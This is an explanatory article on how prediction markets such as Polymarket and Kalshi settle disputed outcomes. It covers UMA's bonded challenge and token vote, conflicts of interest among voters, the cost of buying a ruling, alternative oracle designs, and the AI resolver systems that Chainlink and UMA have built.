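# AI systems as resolvers of disputed prediction-market and contract outcomes

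## How are prediction markets settled, and why are outcomes disputed?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election, a central-bank decision or a football result. The most common kind of contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders read a price of 60 cents as a probability of about 60 percent. Somebody must later establish what happened, and this decision, called the resolution, determines who gets paid. Disputes are rare, but they can involve questions on which people have traded hundreds of millions of dollars. An exchange's employees or a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency then decides the outcome. Some researchers and companies now want a language model, an AI system trained on text, to read the rules and the news and decide which side won.

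The two major platforms are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

### The contract and the ruling

On Polymarket, one unit of USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, buys a pair of shares, one Yes and one No. When the market resolves, the winning share pays one USDC and the other pays nothing. Someone who buys Yes at 20 cents will either gain 80 cents or lose 20. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) counted 1.24 billion Polymarket trades, with a face value of about $110 billion, in 2.37 million markets between November 2022 and September 2026.

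Each market has resolution criteria, written rules that define each outcome, the deadline and the sources to be used. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces a typical set. Yes would win if authentic photos or video, taken and published between May 22 and June 30, 2025, showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wearing a suit. The source was to be "a consensus of credible reporting", and the criteria did not define a suit.

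A trader's payoff depends on how somebody applies those rules to the event. For example, Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on who would perform at half-time in the 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but viewers could not tell whether she was singing. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, reported that Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it had halted trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). A Yes contract therefore paid a dollar on Polymarket and 26 cents on Kalshi, where at least one trader complained to the regulator and asked for $3,700.

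A little arithmetic shows what this does to prices. Write *q* for the probability that the event meets the criteria, *a* for the chance of a Yes ruling if it does, and *b* for the chance of a Yes ruling if it does not. Leaving aside interest and risk, the fair price of a Yes share is

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

If the event is 90 percent likely and the resolver (whoever applies the criteria) errs one time in twenty in either direction, the share is worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, not 0.90. Once the event is over and everyone has seen it, the price is only a forecast of the ruling. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises technology companies and blockchain protocols, writes that where resolution is bad, prices blend the probability of the outcome with guesses about how the mechanism will rule.

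Other contracts carry this risk too. An insurer pays when a loss falls within the wording of a policy, so insurer and policyholder can agree on the damage and still disagree about the payment. Credit default swaps are derivatives that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has occurred.

### Who gives the ruling

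At Kalshi, the exchange's own staff decide how markets settle. According to Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, an operations team checks the outcome against sources named in advance in the market's criteria, such as government statistics or league results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Traders get a quick answer from a company they can identify, but they have to trust that one company, and Kota doubts that the method can keep up with platforms that run thousands of markets at once.

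Polymarket's payouts run through code on a blockchain. This code cannot look up the news, because every computer in the network has to reach the same result from the same inputs, and a live query to a website might return different answers to different machines. The code therefore needs an oracle, a mechanism that reports outside facts to it. Polymarket uses UMA, an optimistic oracle. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it within a challenge window. A dispute leads to a token vote, in which holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote in proportion to the tokens they have committed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found that only 558, or 0.4 percent, had a dispute. The disputed events had attracted $972 million in trading, about $1.7 million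 each, while the average across all the markets that Fan and colleagues counted is nearer $46,000. The two counts cover different periods and a few giant markets pull the first average up, but the size of the gap still suggests that people dispute outcomes mostly where a lot of money is at stake.

A language model would replace the employee or the voters. It receives the question, the criteria and either a set of retrieved articles or a search tool, and it returns an outcome with an explanation. In his essay for a16z crypto, Hall proposes that whoever creates a market should also commit the exact model version and prompt to the blockchain, so that traders can inspect them before they bet. Unlike some token holders, the model has no money on either side. Hall concedes that it may misread an article or invent a fact, but he argues that traders can price in the faults of a predictable model.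 This helps traders more than it helps people who read the price as the probability of an event. A predictable error moves the price away from *q* just as an unpredictable one does, and it misleads those people by the same amount.

### Resolving and forecasting

Resolving a market and forecasting it are different tasks, even though the question has the same wording. A forecaster assigns a probability to something that has not happened yet. Kota explains that the usual test of a forecaster is calibration, meaning that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent probability should occur. A resolver establishes whether something occurred, given the evidence and the criteria. Kota compares this to fact verification, where a system retrieves evidence for a claim and then classifies the claim as supported or refuted.

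An example from Fan and colleagues shows how resolving a market differs from forecasting it. On February 21, 2026, Polymarket traders priced a US strike on Iran by February 28 at 0.20. The strike came on February 28. That doesn't make 0.20 a bad forecast, since events with a one-in-five chance should happen one time in five, but a resolver that ruled No after the strike would have been wrong. A resolver must also pick from a short list of permitted outcomes, so it can't express degrees of doubt. On Polymarket, those outcomes can include "too early to decide" and an even split between the two sides.

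Forecasting and resolving also call for different uses of background knowledge. Of the Yes/No markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026, 74 percent ended in No, which is a sensible starting point for a forecaster. A resolver that relied on this base rate, answering No whenever a search found nothing, would score well overall but fail in cases where something happened and few outlets reported it. But many correct No rulings also rest on a lack of reports, because newspapers seldom report that something did not happen.

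### What people disagree about

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify disputed markets from their rules. They gave four models a dozen worked examples and the rule texts of 549 markets that traders had disputed and 549 that they had not. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from events (conflicting reports, late confirmations, facts that keep changing) and much less from how the rules are worded, which would limit how many disputes careful drafting could prevent. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, since the models may have missed flaws that a good contract lawyer would have caught. In several of the best-known cases the rules did have a gap, although it took an unusual event to expose it.

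Polymarket's market on whether Zelensky wore a suit is the standard example of a dispute over a word's meaning. On June 24, 2025, he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and the New York Post described the outfit as a suit, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* quotes a community-run Polymarket account that posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night." Opponents objected that he wore no tie and that his jacket and trousers did not match, but Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* says the two looked as if they came from the same fabric, in a less traditional cut. In May, UMA's voters had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit.

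Accounts of the ruling differ as well. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved to Yes on July 1 and flipped to No after a dispute, and Hall gives much the same account. However, the vote record in Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* shows three votes by token holders, in which Yes never got more than 7.26 percent. The first two votes, on proposals of June 25 and June 30, came out as "No Suit Yet", and the last, on a dispute of July 4, came out as No, which became final on July 8. Wen and colleagues add that people had proposed and disputed both answers. Since a disputed proposal pays nobody until the vote is over, most likely someone proposed Yes and it never took effect. The voters therefore probably rejected a claim rather than reversing a ruling, which would have been more serious.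 By then the market had seen $242 million in trading. Yes shares never rose above 20 cents in the final stretch, although the photographs had been widely published, because traders were betting on how token holders would vote and could look up their earlier decision.

Traders can dispute an outcome even when the criteria define the key term. In June 2026, Polymarket traders disagreed over whether the United States and Iran had reached a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the criteria required the agreement to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise signal a "lasting end to hostilities". The two governments then produced a memorandum that supported both sides of the argument. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that it declared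 an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but also gave the parties 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Token holders voted Yes. Trading on the question totaled $479 million across all its deadlines, including $177 million on June 15 alone.

The dispute over Polymarket's market on the Venezuelan presidential election of July 28, 2024, was about which sources counted. The electoral commission declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with 51.2 percent of the vote, while the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, also claimed victory and international observers alleged fraud. Polymarket's criteria, quoted in Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, made official information from Venezuela the "primary" source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice." Whoever drafted that sentence presumably expected the press to report the official result. Official information ranked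 first, but credible reporting could settle the market alone, so each side could cite the criteria in its favor. The fuller text in *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* shows that the market on Maduro would resolve to No if the result was still unknown at the end of 2024. CriptoNoticias reported that Polymarket at first showed Maduro as the winner, put that verdict under review and then paid the people who had bet on González. More than $6 million had traded on the election, much less than on the suit market.

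A source can also be clear and authoritative but late. Hall's example is a market on when the US government shutdown of autumn 2025 would end, which depended on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that manages the federal civil service. By Hall's account, President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12 and the agency updated its page on November 13, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. A June 2026 dispute was similar. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any before May 31. Objectors argued that it had sold some in time but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing only after the deadline. The Block reports that the token vote went to No.

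### Facts and interpretation

These cases can be sorted by whether a complete and honest record of the event would end the argument. In some, it would. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* mentions a $217,000 market on a baseball game in July 2025 that paid out on the Dodgers after the Astros had won 18–1, an error anyone could spot from the score. In March 2026, traders who had put more than $115 million into a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by February 28 were arguing about the timeline of the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). A reliable time of death would have settled most of that dispute.

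In the suit market, the record already existed but did not settle the dispute. A perfect count of the Venezuelan ballots would show who got more votes, but not whether the criteria made the commission's announcement decisive. In the shutdown market, both dates were known and the criteria named the website, so the ruling was correct under the market's rules. The losers complained that those rules measured the wrong thing. The losers in the Iran market disputed both the meaning of "permanent" and the facts, saying that nobody had formally signed anything until June 17, two days after the deadline.

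When a dispute is about facts, an AI resolver has to find the right report, read the date correctly and notice when an early report was mistaken. Kota writes that trials by UMA and by Chainlink, another oracle provider, both found reasoning about time to be the main bottleneck. Fan and colleagues had a language model with web search look twice for the first report of each of 256 geopolitical events, with a third search to break ties. They still discarded 48 events because the times differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market. Such errors can at least be counted. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an expert forecaster rechecked 100 rulings by a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, spending an average of 13 minutes on each question, and found four wrong. Those questions were generated to test forecasters, and no trader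 had money on them or a reason to contest the answers.

Disputes about interpretation can't be checked this way. A researcher can report how often the model's rulings agree with the official ones, but if the official ruling is itself in dispute, a high agreement rate may only mean that the model has learned to predict how the voters will decide. A model that ruled No on the suit would have agreed with the token holders and disagreed with the BBC. A model that receives only the criteria and the photographs also has no information about the May ruling, a precedent that traders relied on when they set their prices. A model that searches the web may well find that ruling, along with everything written about it by traders with money on the outcome, and somebody has to decide in advance how much weight to give each.

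## How does a bonded challenge process work, and where does it fail?

The token vote that ruled on Zelensky's suit is the last stage of a longer process, and most markets never reach it. UMA uses deposits to discourage false reports. A proposer, the person who reports an outcome, stands to lose money to whoever catches an error, so most reports should be true and few should need a vote. An AI resolver could replace the proposer, the voters or both, and judging it requires knowing how well people do those jobs now.

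### From a proposal to a payout

After an event ends, a proposer picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket's documentation of November 2026. The bond is in pUSD, a dollar token that Polymarket backs with USDC. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, it stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

A disputer has to post a bond equal to the proposer's. The first dispute sets the proposal aside, and somebody has to make a new one, with a new bond and another two-hour window. UMA's token holders decide the market only if someone disputes that proposal too. They debate on Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days, but it can take longer because a vote can roll over into a later round, as Polymarket notes in its *Predictions Changelog* (2026).

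The reset saves time when the original proposal was careless, since the next proposer will probably get it right. But the disputed proposal still goes to the token holders, even though the market now uses the replacement, and their vote decides only who gets the bonds. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits blockchain code, described this behavior after reviewing a new contract between UMA and Polymarket, and says it is deliberate and carried over from the older contract.

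Voters can answer no, yes, unknown (which produces an even split) or too early, according to *Market Resolution*, a set of technical notes by 0xkowloon. "Too early" counts as a win for the disputer, so a proposer who answers Yes an hour before the result is official can lose the bond even if Yes wins the market a day later. This probably explains why the market on Zelensky's suit took three votes.

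### When is a dispute worth making?

The system depends on somebody finding it worthwhile to challenge a wrong answer. Write *B* for the bond, *G* for what the disputer gains if the voters uphold the dispute, and *q* for the probability that they do. The disputer gains *G* with probability *q* and loses *B* with probability 1 − *q*, so disputing pays on average when

*q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *B* > 0

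which rearranges to

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *G*)

The winner's gain depends on its share of the loser's bond. A table in a May 2026 version of Polymarket's *Resolution* shows the winner getting its own bond back plus half of the loser's. The November version gives no split, so half is the latest published figure. With a $750 bond, the winner would gain $375.

For a watcher who has no bet on the market but thinks a proposal looks wrong, *G* is $375, and disputing pays only if *q* is above 750/1,125, or 67 percent. If the time the watcher spends on the evidence is worth $50, the threshold rises to 800/1,125, or 71 percent. A trader whose shares will pay $2,000 if the proposal falls, and nothing if it stands, gains $2,375 from a successful dispute, so the threshold is only 750/3,125, or 24 percent. With $20,000 at stake, it drops below 4 percent.

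Disputes come mostly from people who are losing money, including many who are probably wrong. This is partly useful, because losing traders are the most likely to be watching during a two-hour window, and with a threshold of 24 percent they will challenge an answer even when they are far from certain. The process is weakest in markets where nobody has much at stake. If a proposer gets a $200 market wrong, a trader on the losing side has little reason to risk $750, and someone with no position in the market needs to be fairly confident of winning the vote.

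The size of the bond matters much less in large markets. The disputed events that Wen and colleagues collected had attracted about $1.7 million in trading each, and $750 is less than 0.05% of that. A trader can even profit from a dispute that is certain to fail, because the dispute delays resolution and keeps trading open. Suppose someone holds 20,000 shares priced at 2 cents each, and the dispute raises the price to 10 cents because other traders think the voters might change the outcome. If the holder can sell at that price, the dispute brings in an extra $1,600 and costs $750.

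The formula also assumes that the same vote decides the bond and the market. For an initial dispute on Polymarket, it doesn't. Write *r* for the chance that the replacement round ends in the trader's favor. With a $2,000 position, the initial dispute pays on average when

375 × *q* − 750 × (1 − *q*) + 2,000 × *r* > 0

Even a trader sure to lose the bond would come out ahead if *r* were above 37.5 percent. The two probabilities will usually be close, since the same people vote on the same evidence. They differ when a proposal is premature. A disputer can win the bond because the answer came too early, then lose the market when somebody proposes the same answer again at the right time.

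In all of these calculations, *q* is the chance that the voters will agree with the disputer, which may differ from the chance that the disputer is right. A watcher who is 95 percent sure that a proposal is false, but thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that the voters will say so, would lose $412.50 on average by disputing it. Someone who looked at the photographs in June 2025 and was convinced that Zelensky wore a suit could reasonably have declined to risk the $750, knowing that the voters had rejected a similar outfit in May.

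### Why voters try to agree

UMA's vote has a secret phase and a public phase, each lasting about a day. In the secret phase, each voter runs their answer and a random number through a hash function and submits the resulting string of characters, which doesn't reveal the answer. In the public phase, the voter publishes the answer and the random number, and the contract checks that they produce the same string. Because answers stay hidden until the secret phase ends, voters can't copy the leading side.

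UMA also fines voters who end up in the minority. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint, UMA describes the fine as a way to push voters toward the correct outcome. The idea is that voters who cannot see each other's ballots will look for an answer that everyone else is likely to find too, and the truth is the obvious candidate. This works well for a baseball score, because every voter can look it up and knows that the others can too.

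When the answer isn't obvious, a voter who wants to avoid the fine should vote the way the majority probably will, whatever the voter thinks happened. Voters therefore look for anything that might help them predict one another, such as an earlier ruling, the mood of the Discord debate or the known views of large holders. The secret phase hides the ballots, but people can still announce how they intend to vote. UMA.rocks, a startup that pools members' tokens and delegates their votes to a committee, accounted for 8 percent of votes in recent disputes, and the Journal found that some traders treat it as a sign of how the whole vote will go.

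A large majority is weak evidence of a correct ruling when voters try to join the winning side. The Journal followed Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in British Columbia who bet $567 that there would be no ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. Wilhelm argued that a deal with Lebanon was not a deal with Hezbollah, but 87 percent of the token vote went against him and he lost. Those voters may have read the criteria and found his argument weak, but the count would have been the same if half of them had been undecided and had joined the side they expected to win.

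A language model tuned to match UMA's past rulings would have some of this problem too, because those rulings partly reflect how voters expected each other to vote.

### Voters with money on the outcome

Token holders can vote on markets they have bet on. The Journal compared Polymarket accounts with blockchain records and found that at least 60 percent of UMA's active voters over the previous year had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, treats the arrangement as an obstacle to Polymarket's hopes of attracting large financial institutions.

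The figures on conflicts could overstate or understate the problem. A Polymarket account shows that a voter trades there, not that the voter had bet on the disputed market. "At least one voter" could mean a person with a handful of tokens who had no effect on the outcome, and the Journal's published figures do not show how many disputes were decided by conflicted votes. The analysis could also count only the links it could trace, so it misses voters who trade through an unconnected wallet or a friend.

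One person can also control several of the ten largest wallets, which would make voting power more concentrated than it looks. A wallet like that of UMA.rocks may instead represent many members, although a small committee decides how it votes.

The fine does little to restrain a voter who has bet on the outcome. Suppose a voter has committed $1 million in tokens and the fine for being in the minority is, for illustration, 0.1 percent. Voting with the losing side then costs $1,000. If the same voter holds shares that would pay $50,000, a dishonest vote is worth casting whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than two percentage points. A holder with several percent of the vote could expect that much in a close contest, and if the dishonest side wins, the honest voters pay the fine.

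The Journal also interviewed a voter known as Scout, whom UMA.rocks had removed from its committee in late April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation. Scout denied manipulating markets but acknowledged routinely betting on disputes in which he voted. He argued that this improved the rulings, because voters without a bet spent "five minutes max" on research while he had a reason to study the case. He has a point about effort, since careful research takes time and an accurate vote earns the same reward as a lazy one that lands on the majority side. However, a bet also gives the voter a reason to look for evidence on one side, and his research helps the market little if he stops once he has found enough to justify his own position.

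James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money. A Polymarket spokeswoman replied that only 0.2 percent of the platform's contracts go to a UMA vote, and that UMA spreads authority across a transparent framework instead of giving it to one decision maker. Neither spokesperson disputed the Journal's numbers in these replies. The 0.2 percent figure is also weak evidence of how important those cases are. More than 1,150 bets had triggered disputes by mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" at Harvard Business School in March and promised improvements.

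### What would a majority cost?

The best-known accusation that someone bought a ruling concerns a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. About $7 million had traded on it. Voters ruled Yes in the last week of March, although the two governments did not sign an agreement until April 30. Critics who examined the blockchain records attributed about five million tokens in three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote, to a single holder. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds on the ground that the market had not malfunctioned. Fry later denied that there was any credible evidence of manipulation, a general denial that evidently covers this case.

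With a quarter of the vote, the holder would still have needed just over a third of the remaining tokens for a majority. The result is consistent with a plot, but also with large voters who wrongly believed that Ukraine had agreed in principle, or who followed one another to avoid the fine. The records show how people voted, but not why. They also show that voters can disregard a clarification. Polymarket's documentation says that voters "should" consider clarifications, and the contract OpenZeppelin reviewed stores them as information without changing the question people vote on.

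This case allows a rough estimate of the cost of buying a ruling. If five million tokens were a quarter of the vote, about 20 million were voted in total. An attacker would need a little over 10 million tokens if they bought them from those voters, since each purchase would also remove an opposing vote, or more than 20 million if they bought tokens that would not otherwise have been voted. UMA traded at between one and two dollars in March 2025, so the attack would have cost between $10 million and $40 million, before counting the effect of such large purchases on the price.

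The attacker could sell those tokens afterwards, so the real cost is the loss on resale. Suppose the attacker spends $20 million and the tokens lose 30 percent of their value when the attack becomes public, a loss of $6 million. To recover that by turning a market from No to Yes, the attacker needs 7.5 million Yes shares at an average price of 20 cents, which would cost $1.5 million and pay out $7.5 million.

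That would have been very hard in the minerals market, where all trades came to about $7 million, which counts against the theory that someone bought tokens specifically for that vote. Such a purchase looks more plausible in a market the size of the one on Zelensky's suit, which had $242 million in trading, but trading volume exaggerates the possible profit. The same share counts again each time it changes hands, and a buyer who wants millions of shares will push up the price and attract attention. As a rule, the vote is safe while the loss on the tokens exceeds the possible profit from a false ruling. As Polymarket's trading grows, that profit rises, and the margin shrinks unless UMA's tokens gain value too.

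People who already own tokens can cooperate to control a vote instead of raising $20 million to buy a majority. The Journal's finding on the ten largest wallets means that a few holders acting together could decide most disputes. The purchase price of a majority is therefore a good measure of protection against outsiders but a poor measure of protection against insiders.

### Growing bonds and splitting tokens

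Other oracles have tried to make disputes harder to win with money alone. Reality.eth, a question-and-answer system on the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone post an answer with a bond, and anyone can replace that answer by posting a different one with at least twice the bond. Each new answer restarts a countdown. When it ends, the latest answer wins, and the people who backed it collect the bonds behind the losing answers. Starting from $10, ten doublings bring the bond to $10,240 and twenty bring it to almost $10.5 million.

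Small disputes stay cheap under this rule and large ones become expensive, which a flat $750 bond cannot achieve. But the richer side can keep raising the bond until the other side runs out of money. Reality.eth therefore lets a participant pay to send the question to an arbitrator that the asker chose at the start. The arbitrator may be a company, a panel of jurors or another token vote. The bonds settle the easy cases, but the quality of rulings in hard cases depends on the arbitrator. If the arbitrator were a model, those rulings would depend on how well it judged the evidence.

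Augur, an early prediction market on Ethereum, has a more drastic last resort called a fork, which splits the system into parallel versions, one for each possible outcome. People who dispute an outcome stake Augur's own token, REP, in growing amounts, and a fork begins if the stake behind a dispute reaches 2.5 percent of all REP. REP holders then have to move their tokens into one of the versions and cannot move them back. Traders can use the version whose outcome they believe.

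A fork directly counters an attacker who buys a majority of the tokens. UMA has a single version, so an attacker who wins a vote still holds tokens in the system that everybody uses. On Augur, the attacker's tokens would end up in a version where a false answer counts as true. If traders avoid that version, the attacker loses nearly the full purchase price instead of the 30 percent assumed earlier. However, a fork takes weeks and forces every holder to act. It also depends on traders agreeing about which version has the right answer, and they might split in a dispute like the one over "permanent" peace with Iran.

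### Fewer proposers

UMA and Polymarket have instead restricted who can propose outcomes. UMA's token holders approved the change on August 6, 2025, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Proposals on Polymarket now have to come from a whitelist, which began with 37 addresses, but anyone can still dispute them. Admission required at least 20 proposals in the previous three months with an accuracy above 95 percent. The Block reports that the list included employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket.

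UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives as reasons that newcomers often proposed too early or chose the wrong outcome, sometimes because other users had encouraged them and then disputed the proposal to collect part of the bond. The challenge condition shows why this works. Someone who has talked another user into an obvious error can expect *q* to be close to 1, so they take little risk to collect the $375.

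UMA reports that the 37 whitelisted addresses made 96 percent of proposals over three months and were right 99.7 percent of the time, against 85.8 percent for everyone else. The other proposers therefore made about two-thirds of the errors with only 4 percent of the proposals. If every wrong proposal costs its proposer $750, a whitelisted proposer would need a reward of about $2.26 per correct answer to break even, while the average other proposer would need about $124. Few people can profit from proposing unless they are very accurate or have a bet on the market.

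The comparison makes the whitelist look somewhat better than it is. UMA selected the addresses for their accuracy and then measured them over the same three months, so a few may have qualified through luck. Accuracy here also means agreement with the final outcome, so the measure misses cases where the proposer and voters agreed on a wrong answer. Still, UMA has also tried using an AI system as a proposer, and 99.7 percent accuracy by this measure is a demanding standard for one to meet.

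Critics quoted by The Block called the whitelist a step toward centralization and argued that clearer market rules would prevent more disputes. Disputes still increased after the change, with more in the first five months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Polymarket has also grown, so the total doesn't show whether the whitelist failed. The whitelist was meant to remove careless proposals on easy questions, but a careful proposer is no better able than anyone else to settle what "permanent" means.

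In November 2026, more than a year after the whitelist took effect, Polymarket still told users in its documentation that "anyone can propose" a resolution.

### Protocol V2 and the people who can intervene

Polymarket resolves some markets without UMA. According to PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?*, the company's own Markets Team resolves markets on Polymarket US, its regulated American exchange. Markets on whether an asset will go up or down over a short period use prices from Chainlink. The contract compares the average price at the start with the average at the end, and resolves to Up if the final average is equal or higher. The same prices always give the same result, and nobody has to propose an outcome or vote on it.

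Protocol V2, a rebuilt set of contracts for Polymarket's markets, brings these methods together. The Block reports that V2's OracleAggregator can connect to UMA, Chainlink and other data sources. It receives a result from an approved reporter and passes it to the contract that pays the traders. An AI resolver could in principle become an approved reporter without Polymarket having to replace UMA everywhere at once.

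Polymarket planned to run test markets until October 30, 2026, and tentatively to use Protocol V2 for all new markets from November 2. There is no public confirmation that it kept to that date. Its changelog has an entry for November 2 about retiring an old data service, but none about the switch. On November 12, Polymarket added tools for signing V2 orders on a test network, but the changelog still had no entry about the switch after the fee changes of November 20. By contrast, Polymarket told developers in advance the hour of its April exchange upgrade.

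Other evidence suggests that ordinary markets had moved to V2. Polymarket lists the V2 contracts as deployed on Polygon, the blockchain it uses, but the test markets needed them there anyway, so this does not show that ordinary markets had moved. Dune, a blockchain data company, describes the test markets in the past tense, as running from September 15 "until the Protocol V2 cutover", but gives no date for the cutover. Polymarket may have switched quietly, switched late or moved only some markets.

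Under either system, people can intervene in a process that looks automatic. On UMA's managed oracle, a resolver with special permission still has to settle a request after its challenge window closes without a dispute. According to Polymarket's changelog, some proposals remain "under review" after their two-hour window has passed. Separate administrators can change the bond, the length of the window and the list of proposers for a single market. OpenZeppelin notes that the new contract doesn't limit how long a market can stay unresolved.

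Disputers also depend on the resolver for their money. Once a replacement round begins, the bonds from the original round stay locked until the resolver settles that round, even though the market no longer needs its result. OpenZeppelin suggested letting anyone trigger the settlement after a grace period, but UMA declined because it wants only the resolver to have that power. OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity problems, but it assumed that every authorized operator would act honestly and did not review UMA's voting system.

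Polymarket can also overrule the voters. The older contracts allow emergency resolutions, pauses and resets, according to the documentation of Substreams, a service for reading blockchain data. In V2, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter the result directly. The Journal reports that Polymarket has rarely overruled UMA, and in the minerals market it let a ruling stand that contradicted its own clarification. Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA partly for legal reasons. Its own staff resolved them until early 2022, when UMA took over around the time that the company settled a case brought by the US derivatives regulator. The outside vote supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform beyond the reach of US rules.

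This distance is hardest to keep when the market is about Polymarket itself. In late 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its American platform before the end of the year. Polymarket opened it to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as going live. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the question went to a blockchain vote. Polymarket controlled the event, had the power to clarify the rules and could have overruled the voters. Replacing the voters with a language model would keep their bets from influencing the decision, but the company would still have all three powers.

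## What does an AI resolver do between the question and the ruling?

An AI resolver restates a market's question with exact dates, gathers sources, extracts the relevant facts and applies the resolution criteria to them. It then returns an answer, usually yes, no, undecidable or too early. A language model with a search tool can attempt all of this in a single request. UMA and Chainlink have published designs that instead divide the work among several components, partly so that software can catch a mistake before it becomes a ruling.

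### From the question to an answer

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a research system that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to resolve 1,660 outcomes from large Polymarket markets. A question transformer rewrites each question before the system searches. For example, "Will the central bank cut rates this month?" might become a question that names the month, the year, the deadline and the conditions for a Yes.

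The dates matter because a search returns articles from before, during and after an event, and Chainlink found that the model confused them. If an article correctly reports on Monday that two governments have no deal, and they sign one on Thursday, a model that overlooks the article's date may wrongly rule No. Chainlink reports consistent gains from explicit dates but gives no figure for this step alone. The system still had trouble counting events over a period, such as Elon Musk's posts about Dogecoin in one month, and putting two announcements in order. Journalists seldom publish such counts, so the system has to do the counting itself.

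An information gatherer then finds pages through a search service such as Perplexity and collects their full text, which preserves corrections and exceptions that a short excerpt may omit. A fact extractor reads the pages, writes out its reasoning and picks an outcome, so it both establishes the facts and applies the market's rule. For a football result, these are practically the same task. But for the market on "permanent" peace with Iran, a model could extract every fact correctly and still have to decide what the rule meant.

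UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot, which started in March 2025, resolves Polymarket questions alongside human proposers. *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) explains that the first version just sent each question to Perplexity, and that it made up facts and did badly on bitcoin prices and baseball scores. UMA then added a component to check the answers and another to fetch data directly. The resulting system has a router, two solvers and an overseer.

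The router sorts questions into prices, sports and everything else. Prices and sports go to a solver that writes a short program to query a data feed, such as the one from the crypto exchange Binance. The program might fetch bitcoin's closing price and convert the timestamp to the market's time zone. Other questions go to a solver that searches the web through Perplexity. If the router has low confidence in the category, it uses both solvers and the overseer compares their answers.

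The search solver has to cite its sources, and a filter deletes any sentence without a web address, but this doesn't establish that the cited page exists or supports the sentence. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) examined AI-generated news timelines on 152 Polymarket markets. The Associated Press was sent 353 web addresses that the timelines had presented as AP stories, and confirmed that none were authentic. Sentences citing those addresses would have passed a filter that looked only for an address.

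The overseer checks the answer's format and dates, looks for signs that it was made up, and compares it with the market price. If the overseer rejects the answer, it tells the router why and suggests a fix, and the router tries again with stricter instructions. After four failed attempts, the overseer marks the market "too early", waits five minutes and restarts the process.

"Too early" is an important answer on Polymarket because premature proposals cause about 80 percent of disputes, according to *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025). But the bot starts work only after a human has proposed an answer, so somebody has already judged that the evidence exists. A bot that proposed answers would have to make that judgment itself. UMA was studying whether to start such a bot when the market price suggested that the outcome was known.

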